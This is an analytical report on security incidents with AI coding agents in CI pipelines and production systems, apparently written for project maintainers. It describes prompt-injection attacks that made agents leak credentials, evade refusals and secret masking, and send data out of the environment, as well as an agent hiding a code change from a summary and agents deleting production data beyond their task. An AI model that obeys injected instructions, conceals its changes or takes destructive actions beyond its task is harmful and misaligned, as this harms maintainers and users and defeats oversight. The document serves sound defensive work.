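Security researchers found similar routes in published workflows, including some run by the agents' makers. In December 2025, Daelman's *PromptPwnd* described an attack on the issue sorter in Google's Gemini CLI repository. Anyone could start the agent by opening an issue. The workflow put the issue's text into environment variables, which prevents a shell from running it as a command, but the model still read the text and could treat it as an instruction.

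Daelman tested this on a private copy with test credentials. The agent published its model key and a GitHub token in the issue, and could have leaked a Google Cloud token in the same way. Google fixed the workflow within four days. Daelman's employer, Aikido Security, which sells a scanner for such flaws, says at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with the same pattern, but doesn't name them.

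The Codex and Claude actions both refuse users without write access by default. The Codex action is vulnerable only if maintainers change that default and also choose a second unsafe setting. Daelman found that if maintainers open the Claude action to everyone, an attacker can almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token. Isbarov and colleagues later failed to abuse Anthropic's issue sorter, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Daelman's finding, since Anthropic had strengthened the action in the meantime and the two teams used different attacks.

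In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published Comment and Control, a set of attacks he developed with researchers from Johns Hopkins University against three agents. According to his post, which ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review put pull request titles straight into the prompt and set no limits on the agent's tools. A malicious title could make the agent reveal the Anthropic key and the GitHub token in its review, but only if the project made its secrets available to pull requests from outsiders.

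Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid $100. It said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and it blocked the command Guan had used to list the credentials. Guan pointed out that other commands can read the same information, and recommended allowing only the tools a review needs.

Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its full model key in a public comment after an outsider wrote an issue and several comments. Google paid $1,337. The SecurityWeek article *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that, according to Guan, Google responded by adding warnings to the agent's prompt but left its tools unchanged. The warnings may make the attack less likely to succeed, but if it does, the agent can do as much damage as before.

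### Who counts as a trusted user

The Claude Code Action's check on write access let through every GitHub App, a kind of account for automated tools, on the assumption that a repository's administrators had installed the app. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) showed that this assumption was false, because an app can open an issue on any public repository, whether or not it is installed there. An attacker could therefore register an app and use it to start the agent wherever a project ran the action automatically on new issues. Workflows that waited for someone to mention Claude also checked that the user was human.

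RyotaK then wrote an issue that looked like an error message with advice on how to recover. The agent followed the advice and copied the job's credentials into the issue. Some of those credentials let an attacker obtain the Claude GitHub App's write access. Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have changed the action for every project that used it. RyotaK reported the gap on 12 January 2026, and four days later Anthropic changed the default so that apps could not start the agent.

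A second route was to edit trusted text after the access check. Anthropic's example issue sorter, which was open to everyone, could leak a token with permission to edit issues. An attacker with that token could wait until a maintainer opened an issue that called a more privileged agent, then edit the issue before the agent read it. The workflow would check the maintainer's access and then give the agent the attacker's text. Anthropic changed the action to ignore text edited after the trigger.

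That repair later proved incomplete. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes how a newer event from a less privileged user could shift the cut-off time. The attacker had to be a collaborator with permission to label issues, but did not need write access to the code. Such collaborators are a much smaller group than everyone with a GitHub account. Anthropic rated this flaw 7.5 out of 10.

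RyotaK received $4,800 for his reports, and Anthropic also closed several ways of getting secrets out of the job. He still advises against opening the action to users without write access. By June he had reported around 50 ways to get commands past Claude Code's permission system.

### Credentials hidden from commands

One of Anthropic's fixes removed secrets from the environment of commands the agent starts. Microsoft (2026) found that this protected the shell but not the file-reading tool, which ran inside the main program and outside the sandbox. The agent could use that tool to read the main program's environment, including the Anthropic key and possibly other credentials. Microsoft showed this in a lab workflow that it had opened to users without write access.

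Two further safeguards failed. Claude would probably have refused to print a recognisable key, and GitHub hides known types of secret in its logs. Microsoft's instructions presented the task as a compliance check and had the agent alter the key slightly, so neither safeguard detected the key. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files in Claude Code 2.1.128 on 5 May.

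Guan's attack on GitHub's Copilot agent depended on the same gap. Copilot removed credentials from the environment of the commands it ran, but the credentials remained in the parent program, where a command could find them. Copilot also scans changes for secrets before uploading them and limits which addresses the agent can contact. But an encoded credential passed the scan, and the agent could send it out through GitHub, which it must be able to reach.

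Someone at the project first had to assign the attacker's issue to Copilot. They had little reason to be suspicious, because the instructions were in a comment that GitHub doesn't display. The attack exposed four credentials. GitHub initially closed Guan's report as a known issue. After he used Copilot's code to show that its designers had meant to prevent such an attack, GitHub reopened the report and paid $500, but called the flaw an existing limitation of the architecture.

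Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Copilot thus all had the same weakness. Their developers assumed that the agent couldn't reach a credential once its commands no longer inherited it. But the parent program still held the credential, and the agent could read it there. A credential that never enters the runner wouldn't be exposed in this way.

### The vendors' own repositories

At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026, Novee Security presented attacks on repositories belonging to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to Security Arsenal's *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (2026), an account with no privileges could open an issue and run code on Anthropic's and Google's runners. At OpenAI, such an account could take over the agent's next scheduled run.

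SC Media reports that in Claude Code's case, the code could expose tokens and allow changes to the repository. A later flaw let the agent send out stolen data. The harness allowed requests to Hugging Face without approval, presumably because the site is well known, but anyone can create a repository there. The attackers hid the data in requests to a repository they controlled.

Google's flaw let a settings file in the repository run commands before Gemini CLI had started its sandbox, according to PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD*. It received a severity score of 10 out of 10. Google fixed it in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and version 0.1.22 of its action, and Anthropic fixed the Hugging Face flaw in Claude Code 2.1.163. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that OpenAI also released mitigations, and warns that other organisations with similar default settings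 may remain at risk.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Researchers staged all of these attacks, but Microsoft began its work because it had already seen prompt injections in public repositories. One targeted a copy of a large documentation project, where an agent could search and read files and open pull requests for anyone who filed an issue. The attacker filed an issue disguised as a request for a diagnostic feature. The agent followed it step by step and proposed a change with hidden code that would have stolen visitors' login sessions from the documentation site. Someone still had to merge the change before the code could take effect. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to practise.

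On 17 February 2026, a month after RyotaK reported the unsafe settings to Anthropic, someone exploited a similar misconfiguration in Cline's workflows. An unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool appeared on npm the same day.

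## How do poisoned updates spread through agents?

Cline's maintainers, unlike Larkspur's, had taken the precaution of keeping issue sorting and publishing in separate jobs, so the agent that read strangers' issues held no publishing credential. Someone still obtained one and released an unauthorised version.

A poisoned update is a release containing something its maintainers didn't put there. An attacker may manipulate an agent in the pipeline to gain access to the release, as probably happened at Cline. The agent can also be the poisoned product, as with Amazon's coding extension. A poisoned package of the build tool Nx used agents that its victims had already installed.

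### From an issue title to a Cline release

On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow in which Claude Code answered new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it, and the agent had a shell. *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, reports that the job's token could only read the code and write to issues (Rizwan, 2026). Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, notes in *Clinejection* that the only secret directly exposed in the job was the key for the model (adnanthekhan).

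But the two jobs shared a build cache, which stores files such as downloaded dependencies for reuse in later runs. Any workflow on the main branch could write to this cache, even if its definition didn't include caching. A job could not overwrite an existing entry, but it could fill the cache until GitHub deleted the old entries, then store its own files under the same names. Until November 2025, this was much harder because GitHub cleared the excess only once a day. Cline's nightly release job, which did hold publishing credentials, loaded its dependencies from the cache.

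Cline's credentials for publishing nightly (preview) releases were as useful to an attacker as its production credentials. The two marketplaces for its editor extension tie a token to the publisher, and Cline published previews and final versions as the same package on npm.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried three more times to reach Cline, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. It then checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because the page didn't list the exposed one. The next day, Khan passed on an anonymous message from someone who claimed to hold working credentials. Cline replied that it had revoked everything.

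At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program was identical to the previous release, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. About eight hours later, Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, then marked 2.3.0 as deprecated and revoked the correct token. StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Because pipelines also download packages, this figure doesn't measure how many people were affected. Rizwan reports no malicious code and no stolen user data. An install script can do anything the user's account can do, so the attacker could have chosen a far more harmful payload.

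Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes the release as an exploit of the same flaw eight days after the flaw was disclosed. Cline had already removed the workflow by then, so the attacker almost certainly stole the token earlier and used it on 17 February. The evidence for the earlier steps is less direct than the evidence for the release.

| Step | What Khan showed | Evidence from the actual attack |
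|---|---|---|
| An issue title makes the agent run outside code | It worked in every attempt on a copy of the repository | Neither Khan nor Cline has identified the issue used |
| The sorting job plants files in the cache | He explained the route and had used the technique elsewhere | Nightly runs from 31 January to 3 February failed in a way typical of his public tool |
| The nightly job gives up its credentials | He inferred this from the workflow and the registries' token rules | Cline confirms that an outsider had the npm token |
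| The attacker publishes a release | He did not attempt it | Version 2.3.0 appeared on npm |

Breaking any of the first three links would have stopped an attack along this route. The agent couldn't have run the outside code without a shell, and the release job wouldn't have loaded the planted files without the cache. Khan also recommended publishing nightly versions under a separate package name, with a credential that works only for that package. Cline required a maintainer's approval in its production release workflow, but anyone holding the token could bypass that workflow and publish to npm directly.

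Cline removed the sorting agent and stopped using caches in publishing jobs. It now also checks revoked credentials directly instead of relying on a management page.

In November 2026, the security firm Depi described a similar attack chain at OpenAI. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, started from the workflow that labelled issues in Codex's repository and claim to have gained control of the pipeline that publishes the official npm package. Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, is more cautious, noting that Depi ran commands and extracted tokens in its own test environment but published no malicious version. Depi also tested the escape from Codex's sandbox under a looser setting than the one in OpenAI's public workflow. GitHub had restricted cache writes by untrusted triggers in June,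 so whether the attack's cache step works depends on the workflow's exact permissions.

OpenAI replaced the labelling agent with a model call that has no tools for running commands. A stranger may still be able to get the wrong label onto an issue, but can't make the model run anything.

### Amazon's extension as the poisoned product

In July 2025, an attacker inserted code into the Amazon Q Developer extension, which adds Amazon's coding agent to the Visual Studio Code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces this to an overly permissive GitHub token in the extension's build configuration. The attacker used the token to commit code to the public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

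The code inserted into the Amazon Q Developer extension for VS Code was meant to call Amazon's command-line agent when the extension started, according to Tenable's vulnerability entry. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) reports that the inserted instructions were intended to delete the user's files and cloud resources. A syntax error stopped the call from working, and AWS found no changes to customers' environments.

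AWS revoked the token, released 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0. Installed copies of 1.84.0 still contain the inactive code, so AWS asks users to remove them. Its bulletin doesn't give the times when 1.84.0 was released and withdrawn, so the length of the exposure is unclear. In its original notice of 23 July, preserved in TheNote's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), AWS described an attempted change that had affected no end users. Two days later, it acknowledged that it had distributed the code with the extension.

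The release process treated anything in the repository as fit to ship. A token without write access would have prevented the commit, and a required human review before release would have given Amazon a second chance to catch it. AWS's account of the break-in does not describe anyone misleading an agent. The agent mattered afterwards, because the extension gave the attacker access to a program built to run commands for the user.

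### The Nx packages and the agents on victims' machines

The attack on Nx, a build tool with about six million installs a week, also began without an agent, on 26 August 2025. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account for the company, explains that one of its workflows pasted pull request titles into a shell command, so an outsider could run commands by putting them in a title. The workflow used `pull_request_target`, and the repository still had GitHub's old default of giving job tokens write access. The attacker used the job's token to start the publishing workflow on a branch containing an altered script, which sent out the npm token.

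The Nx team had already reverted the vulnerable workflow on the main branch. According to the advisory text at CIRCL, this was not enough, presumably because other branches still contained the vulnerable version and a pull request could target one of them.

The attacker published malicious versions of the main package (20.9.0 to 20.12.0 and 21.5.0 to 21.8.0) and of seven companion packages. Nx says they were available for four hours, while Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, says just over five. Both figures leave out the slowest removals, those of the companion packages `@nx/key` and `@nx/enterprise-cloud`, which the advisory lists as removed by 6:20 the next morning, nearly twelve hours after publication.

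When installed, the packages collected GitHub tokens, npm tokens and other secrets and posted them in a public repository under the victim's account. They also searched for the command-line agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If they found one, they started it with options meant to skip its approval prompts and instructed it to list files likely to contain something valuable.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that the first wave leaked secrets from more than 1,700 users, including over 2,000 distinct secrets that researchers verified. Attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public through at least 480 compromised accounts. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the repositories that exposed them.

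The agents contributed little to the theft of secrets through the poisoned Nx packages. About half of the victims had an agent installed, but many of these agents were not set up properly. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received, and Gemini's default restriction to its working folder blocked almost a quarter of the requests sent to it. In many other cases, the agent searched only Nx's directory and returned harmless files. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files that the agents had helped to select, while ordinary code in the same packages stole many more.

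This result may not hold for later attacks. The attacker rewrote the request at least twice during the incident, and models seem to have refused one version, which posed as an authorised security test, more often. The harnesses treated any program running under the user's account as acting for the user, so the model's refusal was often the last obstacle. A limit on which files the agent can reach applies however the attacker words the request.

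At Nx itself, switching to GitHub's newer read-only default would have prevented the attacker from creating the branch and starting the publishing job.

### A dependency that rewrites the agent's guidance

A poisoned dependency can also influence an agent working on the project that uses it. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (April 2026) describes a test of this. The company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, wrote a malicious library in the Go language and a small program that used it to print a greeting. The team then asked Codex, running in an isolated environment without internet access, to change the greeting.

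The build ran the library, which checked whether it was running inside Codex and, if so, created an AGENTS.md file. The file contained instructions for the agent to add a five-minute pause to the program and leave it out of the description of the change. Codex followed them and also added a code comment asking any AI summariser to ignore the pause. The pull request summary didn't mention the pause.

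NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked how it differed from an ordinary compromised dependency and whether a reviewer would see the change in the code. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack added no significant risk, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because the library must already be running code before it can write the file.

OpenAI is right about the harm shown in the test. The program calls the library every time it runs, so the library could have paused it for five minutes without an agent's help. A reviewer who read the changed code instead of the summary would also have seen the extra lines.

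The argument is weaker when the agent can reach something the dependency can't. Suppose Larkspur uses a library only in its tests. That library never runs in other people's programs, but an agent it misleads can edit code that does, and the edit remains after the maintainers remove the library. The library could also alter the source files itself, but someone would have to commit the change. An agent makes this more likely, because it can fit the change to the surrounding code and write a plausible description. The agent may also hold credentials that the build doesn't.

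OpenAI's reply also covers only attacks in which malicious code is already running, but an instruction file can arrive without such code. Playtech's *Un simplu fișier descărcat de pe internet poate transforma ChatGPT Codex* reports that the security company Forever Security found an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder that had led an agent to try to install a malicious npm package. Security software blocked the attempt. The researchers couldn't establish how the file got there, but showed that a web page can trigger such a download. Their reconstruction of the attack succeeded against Codex in more than 90% of tests, under conditions they chose.

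eSecurity Planet reports that by August 2026, after Novee's attack through a writable AGENTS.md file, OpenAI had documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. This doesn't refute OpenAI's answer to NVIDIA.

NVIDIA recommends pinning exact dependency versions, restricting who can change instruction files, and sending alerts when such a file changes unexpectedly. A harness that loaded only the committed version of AGENTS.md would have ignored the one in this test, because the library created it during the build.

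### Publishing credentials, provenance and separate caches

After their incidents, Cline and Nx both replaced long-lived npm tokens with trusted publishing. Maintainers tell the registry which repository and workflow may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub uses the OpenID Connect standard to issue a signed statement of the job's identity. The registry checks this statement against the maintainers' settings and accepts the release without a stored token, so there is no long-lived token for an attacker to steal and use later.

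This proves which workflow made the request, but not that the workflow did what its maintainers intended. An attacker who gets code into the publishing job can release a package while the job runs. The last part of Depi's proposed chain at OpenAI relied on this method. Nx now also requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor, which helps if that person notices something wrong.

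Build provenance is a signed record linking a package to the source commit and workflow run that produced it. The Nx team could tell that the malicious packages hadn't come from its pipeline because they lacked this record. But npm still installed them, because it doesn't block packages without this record. Even a valid record doesn't show that the source code was harmless or that the build used a clean cache.

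A publishing job that doesn't use shared caches has to fetch or build its own dependencies on each run. This takes longer, but it stops other jobs from adding files to the release through the cache. The newly fetched dependencies may still be unsafe, and other jobs can still affect the release through other shared files.

These measures would have affected the incidents very differently.

| Control | Cline | Amazon Q | Nx |
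|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing | No stolen token left to use on 17 February | No effect, since Amazon's own process released the code | No npm token to steal, but the attacker could start the publishing job |
| Provenance required at installation | Blocks 2.3.0, but probably also earlier genuine versions, which had no such record | No effect | Blocks the malicious packages |
| No shared cache in the publishing job | Breaks the route Khan described | No effect | No effect |

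None of them would have helped with Amazon Q, because the attacker's code was already in the official repository when the release process picked it up.

### The pinning dilemma

Users of a package can protect themselves by pinning it, which means installing only one exact version. A developer who had pinned Cline at 2.2.3 would not have received 2.3.0, and pinning Nx would have kept out its malicious releases. But a pinned tool also misses fixes. A project that pinned Claude Code to a version earlier than 2.1.128 still has the file-reading flaw that Microsoft found.

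A vendor's security advisory is supposed to tell users who have pinned a component when to update, but it can come long after the patch. SC Media reports that AWS learned on 20 April 2026 of a flaw in Amazon Q that let a malicious project run commands on the developer's machine, and released a patch on 12 May. AWS's public bulletin, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), is dated 23 June and adds that the user had to accept a prompt to trust the project before the commands could run. Most users received the patch automatically, but anyone who had pinned the affected component went six weeks without an official notice that they needed a newer version.

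The gap was longer for a flaw in OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, which also let files in a project run commands. Check Point Research reported it on 7 August 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in version 0.23.0 on 20 August. The entry in Snyk's widely used vulnerability database, *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting @openai/codex package* (2026), dates from 20 April 2026, so a scanner that relied on it would not have flagged the flaw until eight months after the fix.

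Vendors have a reason to delay an advisory, since attackers can use it to find the flaw. The delay gives users time to update first, but it only helps those who update without being told why. The vendor of a hosted service can repair a flaw for everyone, as OpenAI did with one in the cloud version of Codex that could expose GitHub tokens. According to BeyondTrust's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise*, OpenAI made the repairs between 23 December 2025 and 30 January 2026 and allowed publication on 5 February. Customers couldn't pin the cloud version and got the repairs without doing anything.

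Larkspur's maintainers could pin the version of each tool that runs on their own machines, wait a day or two after a new release, and then update even without an advisory. A one-day delay would have avoided Cline 2.3.0 and all the malicious Nx packages, and it is short compared with the six weeks or eight months that a user who stays on a pinned version might wait for a warning. The delay only works if somebody else discovers the problem in time, so it might not have kept out Amazon Q 1.84.0, whose inserted code failed without doing anything a user would notice.

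## What damage can an agent with production access do by mistake?

An agent can destroy data without an attacker's help if it misjudges what its task requires and its credentials let it act on the mistake. This happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation, payment and customer record software for car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder and Railway, the company's hosting provider, have both published detailed accounts.

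### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April. Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before they reach production. The agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

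The agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a service's data, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required a token for Railway's API, through which programs send Railway commands. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.

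A single request to Railway's API, which required no confirmation, deleted the production database and the backups of its volume within nine seconds. The newest backup that Crane could still use was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

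Crane says that Cursor's built-in instructions and his own project rules both prohibited the agent from taking destructive steps that the user hadn't requested. Cursor also advertises guardrails that can stop commands from damaging production. Crane doesn't explain why the guardrails failed, but the deletion was an ordinary web request, which may be harder to recognise as dangerous than a command to erase files.

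When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause. A model writes it afterwards, in answer to an accusation, and may give a plausible reason whether or not that reason influenced the decision. The deletion request and the token used to make it are much better evidence.

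### Where the founder and Railway disagree

Crane and Railway agree that the token was too powerful and that the API deleted the volume immediately, but they disagree about whether Crane could have had a weaker token. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful because customers can't limit one by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that Railway did offer tokens for a single workspace or project, and that a customer could limit a project token to one environment. Crane's token covered his whole account, the broadest choice. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the options clear and that the easiest path led to a token with more access than the work required.

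If Abdelwahab is right, Crane was wrong that tokens can't be limited to one environment. Crane may still be right that they can't be limited to certain operations, because Abdelwahab describes granular permissions only for third-party app credentials. So a token limited to production, which Crane would have needed for his production domains, might still have been able to delete the production database. After the incident, a customer also asked for scoped keys on Railway's forum, under sungkhum's question *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*

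The accounts differ on the backups too. Crane believed they were on the deleted volume and were lost with it, and he quotes a warning to that effect from Railway's documentation. According to Abdelwahab, the request also triggered deletion of the backups, which made them "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard. Railway also keeps offsite copies of every customer's data in case of a fire or hardware failure. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used to restore the database, so it is unclear whether PocketOS's own backups survived.

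Crane published his account more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. On 30 April, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that both Crane and Railway said the data was back. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* states that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the last few months of data. That claim probably comes from Crane's first account, which he wrote before the recovery.

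### Kiro and the AWS interruption

In mid-December 2025, an agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS) reportedly deleted an environment it was supposed to repair. The Financial Times first reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary, engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

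Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. Someone had misconfigured a role, a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a job, and Amazon says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about it.

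Despite Amazon's tone, the two accounts could both be right. A misconfigured role may have given Kiro too much access, which Kiro then used to delete the environment. Amazon's statement doesn't dispute the 13 hours or the claim that Kiro deleted the environment, and the Financial Times's sources, as GeekWire reports them, don't claim that Kiro got around any access control. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized", but neither account supports that description.

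It's also unclear what the engineers approved. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, an AWS spokesperson said Kiro requests authorization before every action by default. An engineer may have approved the deletion, or someone may have turned off the prompts. The Decoder reports that the AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator and that no second person had to review their changes. Amazon confirms it has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

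The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

The evidence that AI contributed to a run of failures on Amazon's shopping site is weaker. The Financial Times reported four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage on 5 March when shoppers couldn't check out or see prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document for a meeting about the outages originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed the phrase before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions, and Fortune (2026) notes that CNBC also saw internal documents with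 the original wording.

Amazon acknowledges one incident involving an AI tool, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the incident to its own systems rather than to AI, because they let one engineer's error have a wider effect than it should have. It also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. The newsletter Last Week in AWS mocks this distinction between bad code and bad advice.

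In the wiki incident, the deleted phrase and Amazon's denial could both be accurate, since an engineer can make an AI-assisted change without using AI-written code. But the document described a pattern, and Amazon acknowledges only one case. Amazon hasn't published the reviews of the other incidents, so outsiders can't tell whether the first draft overstated AI's role or the later draft left it out.

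NDTV reports further figures from internal documents seen by Business Insider. A disruption on 2 March, triggered partly by Amazon's AI assistant Q, reportedly led to 120,000 lost orders. The outage on 5 March reportedly led to 6.3 million lost orders, after someone deployed a production change without the formal documentation and approval process. If these figures are right, the 5 March outage did far more damage, with no reported AI involvement. Amazon's statement doesn't confirm the figures. None of these accounts describes an agent changing production by itself, as Kiro reportedly did.

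Reports conflict about the review rules that followed. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays the Financial Times's report that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by their junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon told her that no such requirement exists. NDTV and The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describe a 90-day programme for about 335 critical systems, and NDTV adds that two people must review each change. Amazon could run such a programme for all changes without having special approval rules for engineers who use AI, which is what it denied. However, it confirmed only that it had fixed the problem behind the AI-related incident and updated its internal guidance.

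### Four conditions that turn a mistake into a disaster

At PocketOS, four separate weaknesses made one bad decision very expensive. Much less is known about the Amazon cases.

| Condition | PocketOS | Kiro, December 2025 | Amazon retail, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The credential allows more than the task needs | Yes, an account-wide token meant for domains | Yes, on Amazon's own account of the misconfigured role | Unknown |
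| No division between staging and production | Yes, for anyone with this token | Unknown | Unknown |
| Backups inside the same boundary as the data | Yes for the volume's backups, no for Railway's offsite copies | Unknown, and no reported data loss | Unknown, and no reported loss of stored data |
| No delay on irreversible actions | Yes, through the API | Unknown | Unknown |

Railway lets customers separate staging from production, but an account-wide token works in both. The agent could therefore start a task in staging and end up deleting production data. Something similar seems to have happened in July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that backups saved only part of the data and calls the case a lesson in the consequences of unlimited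 permissions.

Each of these repairs would have helped PocketOS. With a token that worked only in staging, the agent couldn't have deleted the production database. Backups outside the token's permissions wouldn't have prevented the outage, but PocketOS would have lost only the data added since the last backup. If the deletion had been delayed, Crane could have cancelled it, since he noticed it and alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

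### Agent failure or access failure?

Amazon blames only access for the Kiro interruption. Crane blames Cursor for letting its agent break its own rules, and Railway for its tokens, backups and unprotected API. Abdelwahab accepts that Railway's API needed fixing but also argues that agents behave differently from people. In Abdelwahab's view, an agent's interpretation of its task can drift, it often doesn't understand what "production" means, and it tends to carry on after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help.

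None of them is neutral. Amazon sells Kiro, Crane had contacted lawyers before he published, and Railway had other customers to reassure.

A person with Crane's token could have done the same damage. Railway's API would have carried out the same request from an employee or an ordinary script, and an employee might also have mixed up two volumes. Even Crane, who created the token, didn't know what it could do. Amazon's argument is partly right, since the permissions determined how much a mistake could destroy.

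A human developer who found a mismatched credential in staging would probably have replaced it or asked a colleague. Few would have searched unrelated files for another token and used it to delete a disk. The agent in Goel's experiment also sometimes went beyond its task when no attacker was involved.

A simple formula helps to separate the two arguments:

expected damage per day = n × p × L,

where n is the number of actions per day, p the chance that an action is a destructive mistake, and L the average loss from one. Backups and delays reduce L. Better models and instructions reduce p, while an agent's speed raises n. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer takes 50 actions a day and makes a destructive mistake once in 100,000 actions. An agent that is twice as careful but takes 500 actions a day would still make five times as many destructive mistakes per day. When Amazon says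 that the same thing could have happened with any tool, it's talking about L. Its argument leaves open whether an agent changes n or p.

Public incidents can't provide a failure rate, because collections such as the AI Incident Database gather press reports and nobody counts the uneventful runs. The reports also miss some accidents, since many companies presumably keep them to themselves. On the other hand, Crane's post about an agent deleting a database drew more than 6.8 million views, and an employee who deleted the same database would hardly have attracted that much attention. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* adds another case (a junction is a link that makes one folder appear inside another), but it doesn't give a failure rate either. There is no comparable figure for people with the same access.

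### Delayed deletion and separate backups

Before the incident, a volume deleted in Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours. In an engineering post, Abdelwahab describes a background process that schedules the volume's removal. The API skipped this delay because Railway had built the API for scripts and pipelines, and assumed that whoever wrote a script had already decided to delete the data. An agent, however, may not decide to delete data until it is running. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has now extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions through the API. Railway also delays the deletion of backups.

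Railway recommends that agents use its connector, which offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no tokens on the user's disk. But an agent can bypass the connector if a more powerful token is stored elsewhere on the machine. The PocketOS agent searched for such a token and called the API directly. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent can't "go rogue" with the connector is therefore too optimistic for machines that hold one.

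Delaying a deletion only helps if somebody notices the mistake in time. PocketOS's customers needed their data every day, but a company might not miss an old archive until the 48 hours are over. If the agent can use the same token to cut the delay short, it could remove this protection. A delay also means that anyone who creates and deletes many test databases has to keep each one for two more days. And an agent can ruin data without deleting anything, for example by overwriting every customer's address. Recovering from that requires a copy from before the change.

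A backup is safe from the agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. Storing it in another building doesn't protect it from a token that works in both places. Railway's offsite copies were meant for disasters, and presumably no customer's token could reach them. Owners also need to test their backups. Crane didn't find out that his newest usable copy was three months old until he needed it.

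Larkspur has no production database, but its agent could publish a half-finished release by mistake. Restoring the repository from a backup wouldn't remove that release from the computers of people who had already installed it. The maintainers could have the job prepare each release, notify them, and publish it a day later unless they cancel. The agent would then need to run without the publishing credential, or it could skip the wait.

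## What does a sandbox around a coding agent enforce, and where has it failed?

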